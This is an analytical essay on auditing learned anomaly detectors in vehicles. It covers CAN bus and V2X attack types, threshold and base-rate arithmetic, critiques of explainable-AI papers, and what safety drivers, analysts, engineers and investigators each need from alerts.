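# Auditing black-box anomaly detectors in safety-critical driving

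## Learned anomaly detectors in vehicles and the people who oversee them

An anomaly detector is a program that scores how far data depart from normal and raises an alert when the score passes a threshold. Banks use them to monitor card payments, and companies use them to monitor office networks. Vehicles have begun to carry them too, because a modern car contains a network of dozens of small computers, called electronic control units, that run the engine, brakes, steering and dashboard and constantly exchange messages. A detector that looks for attacks on this network is called an intrusion detection system. Other detectors look for faulty sensors or for nearby vehicles that send implausible messages.

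Many newer detectors are learned, meaning that they use a model fitted to recorded data rather than the engineer-written rules of older detectors. The model is often a black box, so people can see its outputs but not the reasons for them. This makes it difficult to audit the detector, which means checking, with time to investigate, whether it works as it should and for acceptable reasons. Researchers have proposed attaching explanations to the alerts, but whether these help anyone catch a detector's mistakes depends on what the detector does and who is looking at it.

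### What the detectors monitor

The most studied target is the CAN bus (Controller Area Network), the shared wiring on which control units broadcast short messages. Bosch released the standard in 1986, when cars had no outside connections to defend. A CAN message has an identifier and at most eight bytes of data. It has no sender field (Serag, Tang and colleagues, 2025, *SoK*), so receivers go by the identifier, which normally belongs to only one control unit, but the standard doesn't stop other units from using it. An attacker who has taken over one unit, for example through its Bluetooth or cellular link, can broadcast a forged speed message, and units that rely on the speed will usually accept it.

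Which detectors can catch an attack depends on how the attacker sends the forged messages. Koltai, Ács and Gazdag (2026) distinguish two cases in *CAN We Trust Your Results?*. In a fabrication attack, the forged messages join the genuine ones, often at a higher rate, and a detector that only measures timing can pick up the extra traffic. In a masquerade attack, the attacker first silences the genuine unit, then sends forged messages under its identifier at its usual rate. Because the timing looks normal, a detector can only catch the attack from the message content or the electrical signal on the wire.

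Newer cars add automotive Ethernet, which has far more bandwidth and carries data such as camera video and clock signals. *X-SPUR* (Kim and Jeong, 2026) uses two datasets, one of which comes from a 2020 electric car and includes an attack that replaces the rear-view camera's video stream.

Vehicles also send each other messages every 100 milliseconds that include the sender's position. According to *Know What, Know Why* (2025), the American version is the Basic Safety Message and the European one is the Cooperative Awareness Message. The obvious anomaly is a car that reports a false position. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Misbehavior Detection Under Partially Observable V2X Data* (2026) covers three variants, in which the car repeats one fixed coordinate, adds a constant offset to its true position, or makes up random coordinates for every message. Random coordinates are easy to spot because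 no car can move that far between messages. A constant offset is harder to spot because the reported track has a believable shape and speed and only its location is wrong. A car parked on the shoulder can then appear to be standing in a live lane.

The remaining group consists of sensor readings and the output of the perception system, the software that turns camera, radar and lidar data into a list of objects around the car. A stuck or drifting sensor produces unusual values, which detectors are good at catching. *On Evaluating Black-Box Explainable AI Methods for Enhancing Anomaly Detection* (2024) uses a dataset of this kind, with ten sensor features per vehicle and a label of normal or anomalous.

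A pedestrian whom the camera system does not register is a much harder case. The system then outputs the object list of an empty road, which is normal, so a detector that scores only the list has nothing to flag. It needs other evidence, such as lidar returns from the same spot, an earlier frame in which the pedestrian appeared, or the raw image, if that differs enough from the training images. Even the raw image may not help. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes low-level anomalies, such as a texture defect, from semantic ones, where the meaning of the scene is unusual. Semantic anomalies can lie very close to normal data pixel by pixel, and finding them without labels is hard for any method.

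### From message to alert

Ruff and colleagues give the standard definition. Let $p^+(x)$ be the probability density of an observation $x$ under normal behaviour. The anomalies are the observations in the low-density region,

$$\mathcal{A} = \{x : p^+(x) \le \tau\},$$

where $\tau$ is a threshold. Since nobody knows $p^+$ for a real car, a detector has to estimate it, or estimate something that plays the same role.

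The first step is to choose features, the quantities that the model receives. A CAN detector might use the order of message identifiers, the time between messages, or decoded signals such as speed and engine revolutions. This choice limits what the detector can find, so one that uses only identifiers and timing will miss a well-made masquerade. The detector in Kim and Jeong's paper, X-SPUR, takes windows of up to ten consecutive Ethernet packets, converts their fields into a sequence of text-like tokens and adds the time gaps between packets.

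There are two main ways to train a detector. The first uses labelled attacks to teach the model to tell two classes apart, as a spam filter does. But the model learns the attacks in its training set, and an attacker can invent new ones. Ruff and colleagues note that labelled anomalies often do not exist, and that the available ones rarely cover every way of being abnormal. The second way uses only normal traffic and treats departures from it as suspect. X-SPUR does this with a model that learns to predict the next token in normal traffic, much as a language model predicts the next word.

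For each token, the detector computes the surprisal, $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model assigned to the token that appeared. A token with a probability of one half scores 0.7, and one with a probability of one in a thousand scores 6.9. X-SPUR computes a window's score from the few percent of its tokens with the highest surprisal, then rescales the score for each protocol because normal scores differ sharply between, say, video and clock signals. If the rescaled score exceeds the threshold, the detector raises an alert.

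A toy example shows what the threshold does. Suppose a model predicts the car's speed from wheel sensors, engine revolutions and gear, and scores each speed message by the difference, in km/h, between the predicted speed and the speed in the message. Seven genuine messages score 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 7, where the 7 occurs while the wheels are slipping on ice. Three forged messages score 5, 12 and 40.

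| Alert if the score exceeds | False alerts | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 3 | 0 |
| 4.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 1 |
| 20 | 0 | 2 |

A false alert is an alert raised when nothing is wrong, and a miss is an attack or fault that raises no alert. No threshold eliminates both here, because one forged message looks more normal than one genuine message. Better features might separate the two messages, but with the current features somebody has to decide which kind of error is worse.

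Research papers tend to postpone choosing a threshold. X-SPUR's headline result is an AUC of 0.9987 on traffic from a laboratory testbed. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen attack window scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one, so it summarizes performance across all thresholds without selecting one. Kim and Jeong need a single threshold for their benchmark, and they say openly that they choose it using the attack labels in the test data. Koltai and colleagues likewise set thresholds at the point that gives the best result. A manufacturer has no such labels for an attack that nobody has seen yet.

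### Hand-written rules and the case for learning

When a detector is a written rule, anyone, including a driver or a court, can read exactly why the car ignored a report. *From Trust Scores to Driver Decisions* (2026) describes such a rule for catching false positions. The receiving car estimates the sender's distance from the strength of the radio signal, compares it with the distance implied by the reported position, and drops the report if the two differ by more than a fixed fraction of the estimate. With a tolerance of 50% and an estimated distance of 80 metres, the car drops any report that puts the sender closer than 40 metres or farther than 120.

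Rules have the threshold problem too. Signal strength is noisy, so the check also rejects honest reports. The designers dropped a version that penalised the sender because it eroded trust in honest cars. The rule also cannot test a forwarded report, because the receiver has no signal from the original sender.

Rules work for attacks that somebody has thought of, but extend poorly to others. Koltai and colleagues, summarising an earlier review, describe them as simple and fast but dependent on prior knowledge and poor at generalising. The masquerade attack illustrates this weakness. Judging whether a speed value is plausible requires a model of how speed relates to gear, braking, engine load and much else, and Serag and colleagues report that modelling the full system remains difficult. A learned model learns these relations from recorded driving, without anybody having to write them down,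 and it may flag an attack that no one has described.

UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), which sets the cybersecurity conditions for approving vehicle types, requires manufacturers to detect and prevent attacks, keep monitoring vehicles after first registration, and be able to find attacks in vehicle data and logs. Its list of threats includes malicious messages on the CAN bus and between vehicles. The detection requirement does not specify a technique, so it creates demand for detection in general without favouring learned models over rules.

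Learned detectors have so far generalised less well than their appeal suggests. Koltai and colleagues ran five published CAN detectors on seven public datasets, training them only on normal traffic. Each did well on the data its developers had used, but several did poorly on other datasets. One measure they used was the Matthews correlation coefficient, where 100 means perfect detection and 0 means no better than guessing. A detector that learns the usual order of message identifiers scored 99.6 on recordings from a Volvo and 0 on recordings from a Kia. Another, which draws a boundary around the statistics of normal traffic, scored 96 on one dataset and 10 on the Volvo data.

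The same detector got a misleading 97.8 on the same Volvo data when measured by the more familiar F1 score, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alerts that are correct. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on attacks and on normal traffic, was 56.6. Both figures can be correct only if the detector raised alerts on more than four-fifths of the normal traffic. F1 ignores normal traffic correctly left alone, so it can stay high when most of the test data are attacks.

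### What production vehicles carry

Little public evidence exists about anomaly detectors in vehicles on sale, and most of it suggests that they use fixed rules rather than learned models. Yekta, Loza and colleagues (2025) state in *From ECU to VSOC* that manufacturers have recently set up vehicle security operations centres, where staff monitor a whole fleet. Some of the centres' input can come from the standard security events defined in AUTOSAR, a widely used specification for vehicle software. Each event is a fixed condition, such as a failed attempt to unlock a control unit through the diagnostic interface. Yekta and colleagues found such events for 13 of the 26 diagnostic services they examined. The events allow full logging of 20 of 53 known attack techniques and partial logging of another 10. The trade outlet Auto Innovations also describes in-vehicle detection as rules-based and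 adds that the AUTOSAR sensors often meet only minimum standards.

*Security Monitoring for High Performance Vehicle Computers* (Shukla and Chatterjee, 2026) describes the nearest thing to a production anomaly detector. The system combines rules, signatures of known attacks and "lightweight behavioral analysis" of the vehicle computer's operating system. Shukla and Chatterjee report "practical series deployments", meaning use in mass-produced vehicles. The behavioural analysis might use a small learned model or simple statistics.

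The deep learned detectors, by contrast, appear in the 2025 and 2026 literature as research. Kim and Jeong tested theirs on recorded traffic, as did Koltai and colleagues with their five, and VeReMi, the best-known dataset of false position messages, comes from a simulator. Hardware is one obstacle to deployment. Kim and Jeong note that large generative models of network traffic need more memory than control units have and take too long to respond. It is even harder to tell whether perception monitors are in use. Ruff and colleagues mention autonomous driving as a field where anomaly detection helps to make systems fail-safe, but they do not mention what is installed. A manufacturer could also run a learned detector without announcing it. On the public record, then, production vehicles use rules and probably light anomaly detection, while the opaque models that raise the auditing concern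 have mostly yet to reach production.

### The people who receive the alerts

A safety driver sits in a test vehicle and must take over when the automation fails. From the vehicle, the driver gets only the signals the developer has connected to the cabin, perhaps a light, a tone or a request to take the wheel, and has only seconds to use them. The driver can also watch the road, which is a better source of information when the automation has missed a pedestrian.

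A remote operator monitors the vehicle, advises it or drives it over a network. The operator sees camera streams and status data on a screen, along with the detector's alerts if the company passes them on. If the detector has flagged the camera traffic, the video that the operator would naturally use to check the alert may itself be forged.

A security analyst investigates alerts, often in an operations centre. In the scheme of Yekta and colleagues, the analyst reads an entry in an incident management system that shows which diagnostic service somebody called, with which parameters, and why the control unit refused. A playbook guides the checks, and maintenance records can show whether the car was simply in a workshop at the time. But for some operations the log holds only a hash, a short fingerprint of the data, because full requests could overwhelm a small control unit or leak confidential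 content. Mobile data also costs money, and the prototype in *A Multilayered Security Infrastructure for Connected Vehicles* (2023) needed a component in the car to filter what went to the analysts. With a learned detector, the network traffic that set off the alert may never leave the vehicle.

An engineer builds the detector, tunes it and is responsible for it. Engineers see alerts in bulk, as logs from test vehicles. Unlike the others, they can open the model, inspect the training data and rerun a case, and this access is important. Koltai and colleagues rebuilt one published detector from its description and found that two columns of counts in the paper had apparently been swapped, which inflated its results. The original authors confirmed the inconsistency, but by then other researchers had widely cited the work.

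An accident investigator works only from the data that the vehicle or the manufacturer stored, not from live alerts. Regulation 155 requires data that allow an analysis of attempted or successful cyber-attacks, which helps if a forged speed message caused the crash. These data help less if the camera system never registered a pedestrian. In that case the detector may have raised no alert, and the investigator has to work out why the log is empty.

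## The argument that opacity prevents auditing

The usual complaint about black-box detectors in vehicles is that they are hard to audit. In *On Evaluating Black-Box Explainable AI Methods for Enhancing Anomaly Detection*, Nazat, Arreche and Abdallah (2024) write that models that look for intrusions "often operate as black boxes", which restricts the ability of security experts and safety drivers to "effectively audit and protect" autonomous driving systems. They offer no experiment or citation for this claim. To test a remedy, they train six detectors, apply two methods that estimate how much each input contributed to an output, and score the resulting explanations. In *XAI-based Feature Ensemble for Enhanced Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Nazat and Abdallah (2024) repeat the complaint and add that user trust and regulatory compliance are also at stake.

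Nazat, Arreche and Abdallah expect several benefits from explanations. After a wrong verdict, developers could see which factors contributed and prevent a repeat. Security experts could validate decisions, and investigators could use the explanations after an accident. Getting from "the detector is opaque" to these benefits takes roughly four premises, which the paper does not spell out:

1. Nobody can read a detector's reasons from the detector itself.
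2. A person can audit a verdict only by knowing the reasons for it.
3. Explanation methods supply those reasons truly.
4. People who have the reasons catch more of the detector's errors.

The first two premises describe a problem, and the last two present explanations as the solution. Someone could accept the first two and still reject the last two, for example by replacing the black box with a simpler model. Nadeem, Vos and colleagues (2022) argue for that option in *SoK: Explainable Machine Learning for Computer Security Applications*, a review of 75 studies. The third premise may also be stronger than the argument needs, since *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* holds that even approximate explanations can make teams of clinicians and AI more accurate. Evidence for the fourth is limited, because the 2024 experiments involved no human participants and Nadeem and colleagues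 found user studies in only 14% of the cases they reviewed. Experiments covered later address whether explanations are true and whether they help people. The first two premises can be tested now by examining the detectors and what an audit requires.

### Three sources of opacity

A detector is opaque to someone who cannot work out, with the access they have, why it gave a particular output. The same detector can therefore be opaque to an accident investigator and clear to the engineer who wrote it.

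In *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016), Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity, and they call for different remedies. One is secrecy. If a supplier sells a manufacturer a detector as a sealed program and treats its workings as a trade secret, the manufacturer's analysts can't read it, even if it is only a list of twenty rules. A contract or a regulator could require the supplier to disclose the rules, and no explanation method would be needed.

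Opacity can also come from lack of training. An investigator who knows brakes and tyres may learn nothing from being given the full source code. The remedy is to train the investigator or hire somebody who can read code.

The last is the complexity of the model itself, which can make it hard to understand even for an expert with full access. Size contributes to this, but small models can be hard to understand too. The neural network that Nazat, Arreche and Abdallah describe has one hidden layer of 16 neurons. With six inputs and one output, it has 129 adjustable numbers, which would fit on a single page. An expert could use them to compute the network's verdict on any message by hand, but would not learn from them why the network reached it, because each number matters only in combination with the others.

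Of the sources of opacity Burrell lists, only complexity supports the premise that *nobody* can read the detector's reasons. Secrecy and lack of training prevent only some people from reading them. Safety drivers face an obstacle that Burrell doesn't list, because they have no time to investigate even if the detector is a single line of arithmetic.

### Black boxes that people can read

Nazat, Arreche and Abdallah call all six of their models black boxes, including a decision tree. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the speed exceeds a certain value, in which each answer leads to another question or to a verdict. Nazat and Abdallah also call decision trees black boxes in their follow-up. Nadeem and colleagues, following what they describe as the consensus in machine learning, classify neural networks as black boxes but decision trees as white-box models, whose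 workings people can read.

Size explains some of this disagreement. The tree in the 2024 paper can apply up to 50 tests in a row, and each of its endpoints must cover at least four training messages. The VeReMi training set of simulated position messages has 695,684 entries, so the tree could in principle have up to 173,921 endpoints, too many for anyone to read in full.

An auditor could, however, find the reason for a single verdict without any explanation method. The VeReMi models have just six inputs (position and speed in three directions), and each question in the tree compares one input with one threshold. Any path through the tree, no matter how long, therefore reduces to a lower and an upper limit on each input, or at most twelve comparisons. An auditor could print these limits for any alert. For example, they might be an east–west position between 4,210 and 4,236 metres, a north–south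 position above 5,800 metres and an eastward speed below 0.3 metres per second. Together, the limits would be the complete and true reason for the verdict.

It would also be a worrying reason, because those numbers describe a place on the simulated map, and the tree may have memorised the false positions given in the forged messages it was trained on. If the simulated attacker always repeats the same false coordinate, memorising it is enough to catch the attack, but the tree will miss a real attacker who picks a different one. Nazat, Arreche and Abdallah report that the east–west coordinate was the most important input for every model but one, which is consistent with this worry but doesn't prove it. The tree is therefore evidence against the premise that nobody can read the reasons, but it gives some support to the premise that auditors need them.

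Whether a person can read a model depends on more than its type. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) questions the common assertion that linear models, which add up weighted inputs, are interpretable while deep networks are not. Nadeem and colleagues mention studies that turned a readable model into a black box by replacing the names of its inputs with integers. An auditor who learns that "input 17 exceeded 0.4" cannot use that reason without knowing what input 17 is.

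The ten-sensor dataset, which the paper calls Sensor, is a harder case for the argument. Its "sensors" are mostly checks on messages and driving, and the paper publishes a normal range for each. Five of them are:

| Feature | Normal range |
|---|---|
| Speed | 50–90 mph |
| Headway (time gap to the vehicle in front) | 0.3–0.95 seconds |
| Message frequency | 1–10 per second |
| Lane alignment | 1–3 |
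| Relative size of consecutive messages | 50–200% |

According to the paper, any vehicle that deviates from the normal range can count as anomalous. This definition is already a rule that a programmer could write as ten comparisons, and every alert could name the range that the vehicle had left. Some details would need clarifying, because the table gives "0/1" as the normal range for three yes-or-no features without specifying which value is normal.

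The paper's own results suggest that a rule of this kind would work. The best model on the Sensor data, a version of AdaBoost built from one-question trees, scored 1.00 on all four measures. It is in effect a points system. Each question tests one feature and adds or subtracts points, and the total determines the classification. An engineer can merge the questions about the same feature, which leaves ten small scoring tables however many questions the model contains. The neural network in the same comparison reached an accuracy of at most 0.55, although Nazat and Abdallah later got 0.89 with a neural network. On these data, then, a black box makes the detector more opaque without making it more accurate.

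Deep detectors are still opaque. An auditor of a model of raw network traffic, such as X-SPUR, has no published range to check against, and a well-made masquerade attack may show up only in the relations among many signals. The premise that opacity prevents auditing seems true of those detectors, but the 2024 paper tests its remedy partly on models and data where the premise doesn't hold.

### Whether an audit needs reasons

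The second premise conflates two things an auditor might want to know about a verdict. One is whether it was correct. If a nearby car reports that it is standing in the lane ahead, while camera and radar both show an empty lane, an alert about that car was correct regardless of how the detector produced it. The other is whether the detector reached the verdict for acceptable reasons. Nobody can check reasons without knowing something about them, so the premise is true by definition if auditing means checking reasons. The dispute is over whether an audit that checks only correctness is good enough.

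The best argument for looking beyond test results is that a detector can be right for a bad reason, and a test may not reveal it. Suppose engineers stage all their attacks on a test track in the afternoon, when the engine is warm, and record normal driving in the morning. The detector could learn that a high coolant temperature means an attack. It would then score almost perfectly on held-out recordings from the same days, which have the same flaw. On the road, it would raise alerts on every long drive and miss attacks on a car that had just started. Anyone who learned that the detector relied on coolant temperature would spot the problem immediately.

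Nadeem and colleagues argue that a model may pick up accidental correlations that give it the "illusion of being performant", and that it may have weaknesses an adversary can exploit to evade detection. They add that courts do not admit a model's output as evidence unless a forensic analyst can justify how it links to the case. This requirement matters for accident investigators, who may have to defend a conclusion to people who have never seen the test results.

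But people rely on many things whose workings they can't explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anybody knew how it relieved pain, and they still aren't sure why lithium stabilises mood. The drugs' track record justified prescribing them. Acting on plausible explanations has also done harm. For decades, surgeons treated breast cancer by removing as much tissue as possible, based on a theory of how the disease returned, until clinical trials showed the theory was wrong.

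Some philosophers therefore hold that reliability is enough. Reliabilism is the view that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, even if the believer cannot say why the process works. Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma apply a version of it to medical AI, though they think ethical questions remain even when the results deserve trust (summarised by Ganapini, 2021, in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*). Maya Krishnan criticises the demand for interpretability, arguing that the term has no precise meaning when applied to algorithms and is therefore a poor tool for solving the problems that led people to ask for it (summarised by Pedeferri, 2021, in *Against Interpretability*). On this view, somebody worried about errors or bias should look for them directly.

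The standard example of being right for the wrong reason supports the reliabilists. Researchers call such behaviour in a model the Clever Hans phenomenon, after a horse in Berlin that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping its hoof. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that Hans was responding to small movements of the person asking the question. Pfungst had no access to the horse's reasons, but he had people ask questions to which they did not know the answer, and Hans failed. An engineer could expose the coolant problem in the same way, by staging an attack on a cold car, which the detector would miss.

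The 2024 paper also contains an example, probably by accident. On the VeReMi data, the best neural network and the best support vector machine (a model that draws a boundary between two classes) both have an accuracy of 0.67, a precision of 0.67, a recall of 1.00 and an F1 score of 0.80. Of the 993,834 messages in the dataset, 664,131 (66.8%) are normal. A program that answered "normal" to every message would get the same four scores if the evaluation treated "normal" as the class to be found, so these two detectors very likely never raised an alert. Nazat, Arreche and Abdallah also noticed that the support vector machine's accuracy stayed the same when they removed its four most important inputs. They suggest that the dataset may have too few features, but a constant answer would be a simpler explanation. The same four scores appear in Nazat and Abdallah's follow-up, for other classifiers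 on a version of the task with several attack types.

The Sensor results have a similar problem. The paper lists 5,000 normal and 5,000 anomalous samples. With equal classes, the best decision tree's precision of 0.89 and recall of 0.93 would imply an accuracy of about 0.91, but the paper reports 0.86, so either the counts or the scores are wrong. An auditor can find both problems with basic arithmetic, without knowing what any of the models relied on.

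These cases are enough to show that the word "only" in the second premise is wrong. But outside testing depends on somebody thinking of the right test. Pfungst knew what to test because he suspected the questioner, whereas an engineer who never suspects the coolant will never stage the attack on a cold car. An explanation could therefore be useful even to a committed reliabilist, as a source of suspicions to test.

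### Attackers who adapt and failures that are rare

The comparison with medicine is also weaker than it looks. A trial of aspirin is informative because the next patient's headache will resemble the headaches in the trial. But an attacker can study which attacks a detector catches and then build one that it misses, so a 99% success rate on last year's attacks may be a poor predictor of the detector's success on next year's.

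Even without an adversary, a vehicle detector's track record in one car is a poor guide to its performance in another, as tests by Koltai and colleagues showed. In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote argues that opacity in medical models is a problem insofar as it makes it harder to ensure that a model generalises or that clinician and machine make good decisions together. Opacity in vehicle detectors is therefore a problem by the first of these criteria.

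Rare failures cause a further difficulty, and here the arithmetic is simple. Suppose a detector catches all of $n$ staged attacks. If its true miss rate were $p$, the chance of such a clean run would be $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest miss rate that the result leaves reasonably open:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

After 300 staged attacks without a miss, an auditor can be fairly confident that the miss rate is below 1%. To be equally confident that it is below one in 10,000, the auditor needs 30,000 staged attacks without a miss. These bounds apply only to the kinds of attack that were staged.

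Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, offer another reply to the reliabilists. They report that several authors have called the preference for interpretable medical AI a potential "lethal prejudice", because it may reduce accuracy and therefore lead to deaths. They answer that accuracy helps patients only through what people do with the output, so a preference for accurate black boxes could be lethal as well. A parallel for vehicles would be a security analyst who gets a correct alert, can't make sense of it and closes the ticket. How often this happens is an empirical question that the philosophical argument can't settle.

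It is less clear that knowing the reasons for alerts solves the problem of adaptation. Suppose an analyst learns that a detector raised an alert because speed messages were arriving too often. That reason explains one fabrication attack well, but the analyst still can't tell from it whether the detector would catch a masquerade, in which the messages arrive at the normal rate. Missed attacks are an even bigger problem because they produce no alert to explain.

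A model that people can read as a whole does better here. For example, an auditor can work out from the signal-strength rule for false positions that a car estimated to be 80 metres away can claim to be 100 metres away and pass. An attacker who gets hold of the rule can work out the same thing, so Nadeem and colleagues count adversaries among the people who use explanations. Still, the auditor can learn about the attack before it appears in any track record.

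So the reply to the reliabilists succeeds in part. A detector's past performance doesn't fully show how it will perform against an opponent who adapts, and knowing how it works can provide some of the missing information. But this mostly supports using readable models. It gives much weaker support to explaining an opaque model's alerts one at a time, which the 2024 paper proposes to improve.

### Unusual and malicious

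These detectors are hard to audit partly for reasons unrelated to opacity. In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson asked why machine learning was so little used in real network intrusion detection despite years of research. One reason they gave was the "semantic gap", meaning that a detector can identify unusual activity perfectly without establishing whether it is an attack.

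Many unusual events in a vehicle are harmless. A software update can change the timing of messages, and a mechanic who plugs in a diagnostic tool sends commands that never occur on the road. If the analyst gets a completely faithful explanation, meaning one that reports what the detector relied on, it might show that the alert went off because a certain message arrived every 8 milliseconds instead of every 10. The analyst would still need the maintenance records or the release notes to find out whether an attacker, an update or a failing control unit changed the interval, because the model doesn't contain that information.

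The Sensor data illustrate the gap without a black box. Their normal speed range starts at 50 mph, so by the published definition a car moving through a traffic jam at 20 mph is anomalous. The normal headway range ends at 0.95 seconds. That may suit platoons (groups of automated vehicles that follow each other closely), but an ordinary driver who keeps the two-second headway taught in driving lessons would set off an alert for the whole journey. The reason for the alert would be easy to read (headway 2.0, limit 0.95), but it would not be evidence of an attack.

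The gap also makes it harder to define an error. The alert about the careful driver is correct if the detector is meant to report unusual traffic, but false if it is meant to report attacks. An auditor has to settle which purpose applies before counting the detector's mistakes, and a person, not an explanation method, has to write that purpose into a specification.

### Two false alerts a second

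Attacks are also rare, which would remain a difficulty even if the detector were fully transparent. Suppose a car's network carries 2,000 messages a second and one message in ten million belongs to an attack. A detector catches 99% of attack messages and raises a false alert on only 0.1% of normal ones, which would be excellent figures for a research paper.

The normal messages produce 2,000 × 0.001 = 2 false alerts every second. Attack messages turn up at a rate of 2,000 ÷ 10,000,000 = 0.0002 a second, or about one every 83 minutes, and the detector catches nearly all of them. The share of alerts that are genuine follows from Bayes' rule. With $d$ for the detection rate, $f$ for the false-alert rate and $b$ for the share of attack messages,

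$$P(\text{attack} \mid \text{alert}) = \frac{d\,b}{d\,b + f(1-b)} = \frac{0.99 \times 10^{-7}}{0.99 \times 10^{-7} + 0.001 \times (1 - 10^{-7})} \approx 0.0001.$$

About one alert in 10,000 is real. Catching 100% of attacks instead of 99% would barely change this. For even half the alerts to be real, the false-alert rate would have to fall by a factor of about 10,000, to roughly one false alert every 83 minutes.

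The calculation doesn't depend on how the detector works, so it applies equally to a deep network and to a simple, readable rule. Explanations could still help analysts dismiss each alert faster, but not fast enough to make reviewing them all practical. One car produces 7,200 false alerts per hour of driving, which would take an analyst 120 hours to review at one minute each. If explanations cut this to five seconds each, the review would still take ten hours.

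Real systems would group alerts before showing them to an analyst. Forged speed messages usually have to be sent repeatedly to have an effect, so a system might notify the analyst only if at least ten messages out of a hundred look suspicious. This rule would miss a single forged command. It could also produce false notifications when a worn sensor or an icy road affects thousands of messages in a row, although false alerts that occurred at random would almost never reach the threshold.

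Because attacks are rare, an auditor can measure a detector's false-alert rate much more easily than its missed-attack rate. Fifteen minutes of ordinary traffic contain 1.8 million messages and about 1,800 false alerts, enough for a good estimate of the false-alert rate, but only 0.18 attack messages on average. Collecting 300 attack messages would take more than 400 hours of driving, and the auditor would need a way to identify them without relying on the detector.

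## The kinds of oversight that explanations are meant to support

Nazat, Arreche and Abdallah say that opacity gets in the way of auditing, and they mention security experts and safety drivers together, though the two do very different work. A security expert can spend minutes or hours on an alert, while a safety driver may have three seconds to overrule the car. Engineers, accident investigators and approval authorities also check detectors, and they have weeks or months. Explanations might help with any of these five jobs, but each needs different information. The times below are rough.

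| Job and who does it | Decision | Time | Can anyone establish the truth? | What an explanation must contain | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live intervention (safety driver, remote operator) | Overrule the car or let it continue | Seconds | Sometimes, by looking at the road | What the car is reacting to, and whether its own sensors agree | The person stops wrong actions and leaves right ones alone |
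| Alert triage (security analyst) | Dismiss, investigate or escalate | Minutes | Rarely at the time | What was abnormal, and what separates an attack from harmless causes | Real attacks reach investigators and false alerts don't use up the day |
| Validation before release (engineer) | Release, retrain or redesign | Weeks to months | Yes, for staged attacks | What the detector relies on across many cases, including misses | Defects come to light before release |
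| Reconstruction after an incident (investigator) | What caused it and what to change | Weeks to years | Often in part, from stored data | What the detector computed at the time, in a form others can reproduce | Independent investigators find the same, correct cause |
| Showing compliance (manufacturer, approval authority) | Grant, refuse or withdraw approval | Months, then yearly reports | Yes for the paperwork, no for future attacks | Evidence about the whole system | Inadequate systems don't get approval |

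Live intervention leaves no time to investigate, so it isn't an audit in the strict sense. Triage, the quick sorting of alerts, barely counts as one. Drivers and analysts mostly use the detector's output to judge something else, such as the car's behaviour or a possible attack, while engineers judge the detector itself.

### One forged message

Suppose an automated car with a safety driver is travelling at 25 metres per second (90 km/h). A car parked on the shoulder ahead broadcasts its position with a constant sideways offset of 3.5 metres, about the width of a lane, so it appears to be in the automated car's path. The automated car brakes at 6 metres per second squared. Half a second later, its anomaly detector raises an alert about the position messages. A van is following one second behind, and its driver takes 1.5 seconds to react before braking just as hard.

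If nobody intervenes, the van hits the car 3.5 seconds after braking begins. The safety driver can prevent this by releasing the brake within 2.8 seconds of the start of braking, which leaves 2.3 seconds after the alert. A display could help by showing "Braking for reported car; camera and radar see a clear lane." This tells the driver what the car is reacting to and why that may be wrong, and the driver can check by looking up. A feature attribution, which assigns each input a share of the output, might instead show that the sideways position contributed 60% of the anomaly score. Even if that figure is faithful, the driver can't act on it in two seconds.

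An explanation of the braking alone could mislead the driver further. "Braking for a stopped car ahead" would accurately explain why the car braked, but it would also repeat the attacker's false claim. In daylight the driver would see that the lane was empty, but in fog or just below the crest of a hill, the display would make the forgery more convincing.

The alert then reaches an analyst, who has perhaps five minutes. The clear lane shows that the reported position was wrong, but not why. Satellite signals that bounce off buildings can shift a car's reported position by several metres even when nobody has tampered with it, so the analyst needs to compare the report with those from other cars nearby. If a dozen cars on the same stretch all reported shifted positions, poor satellite reception is the likely cause. If only the parked car did, by exactly 3.5 metres in 40 consecutive messages,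 a falsified position or a broken receiver is more likely and the analyst should escalate. The attribution would direct the analyst to the right field of the message, but the other cars' reports have to come from outside the detector.

Bhusal, Shin and colleagues (2023), in *Modeling Explainability in Security Analytics*, describe analysts using explanations to guard against "blind faith" in a model. Their example is a port scan, in which an attacker tries many connections to find a way into a network. An explanation supports the alert if it lists many short connections and few successful logins, which are typical of a scan. They tested explanations on system logs, malware and altered images, not on vehicle data. For the forged position, an equivalent explanation would show the fixed offset. A detector that scores each message separately can't provide this, because no single message contains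 the pattern.

Bhusal and colleagues describe a different use of explanations, in which a detector's designers check that the model relies on relevant features and not on spurious ones. Before release, an engineer could stage the same forgery and would already know that the position was false, so the aim would be to learn how the detector responds when the forgery changes. The engineer could try offsets of 1, 2 and 10 metres, or move the whole scene to another road. If the detector has memorised false coordinates, as the decision tree trained on VeReMi may have, the alert will disappear when the scene moves.

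The attribution that was useless to the driver is valuable to the engineer. If it points to an absolute map coordinate, the engineer has reason to suspect memorisation and run the test. But the attribution covers only one alert, and the engineer also needs to know which offsets the detector did not flag.

Suppose now that the van did hit the car, and an investigator asks months later why the car braked. An explanation of the alert doesn't answer this, because the driving software applied the brakes half a second before the detector raised the alert. The investigator needs the received messages, the brake command and the design decision that let the software act on a report the car's own sensors didn't confirm. The alert is relevant to the narrower question of whether the detector could have warned sooner. To answer that, the investigator has to run the same version of the detector on the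 same stored inputs, but an over-the-air update may have replaced that version since the crash.

Vela and Pellicer (2026), in *Forensic-Oriented Intrusion Detection Using Synthetic Network Traffic Data and Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, require forensic explanations to be faithful to the model, identical every time for the same input, and understandable to investigators, lawyers and judges who know nothing about machine learning. They keep the original recordings read-only, identify each file by a hash, and log every later processing step with a timestamp. Their data come from an office-type network, but the same requirements would apply to a crash investigation. A court could understand the safety driver's one-line display, but nobody could reproduce it without the stored inputs and software.

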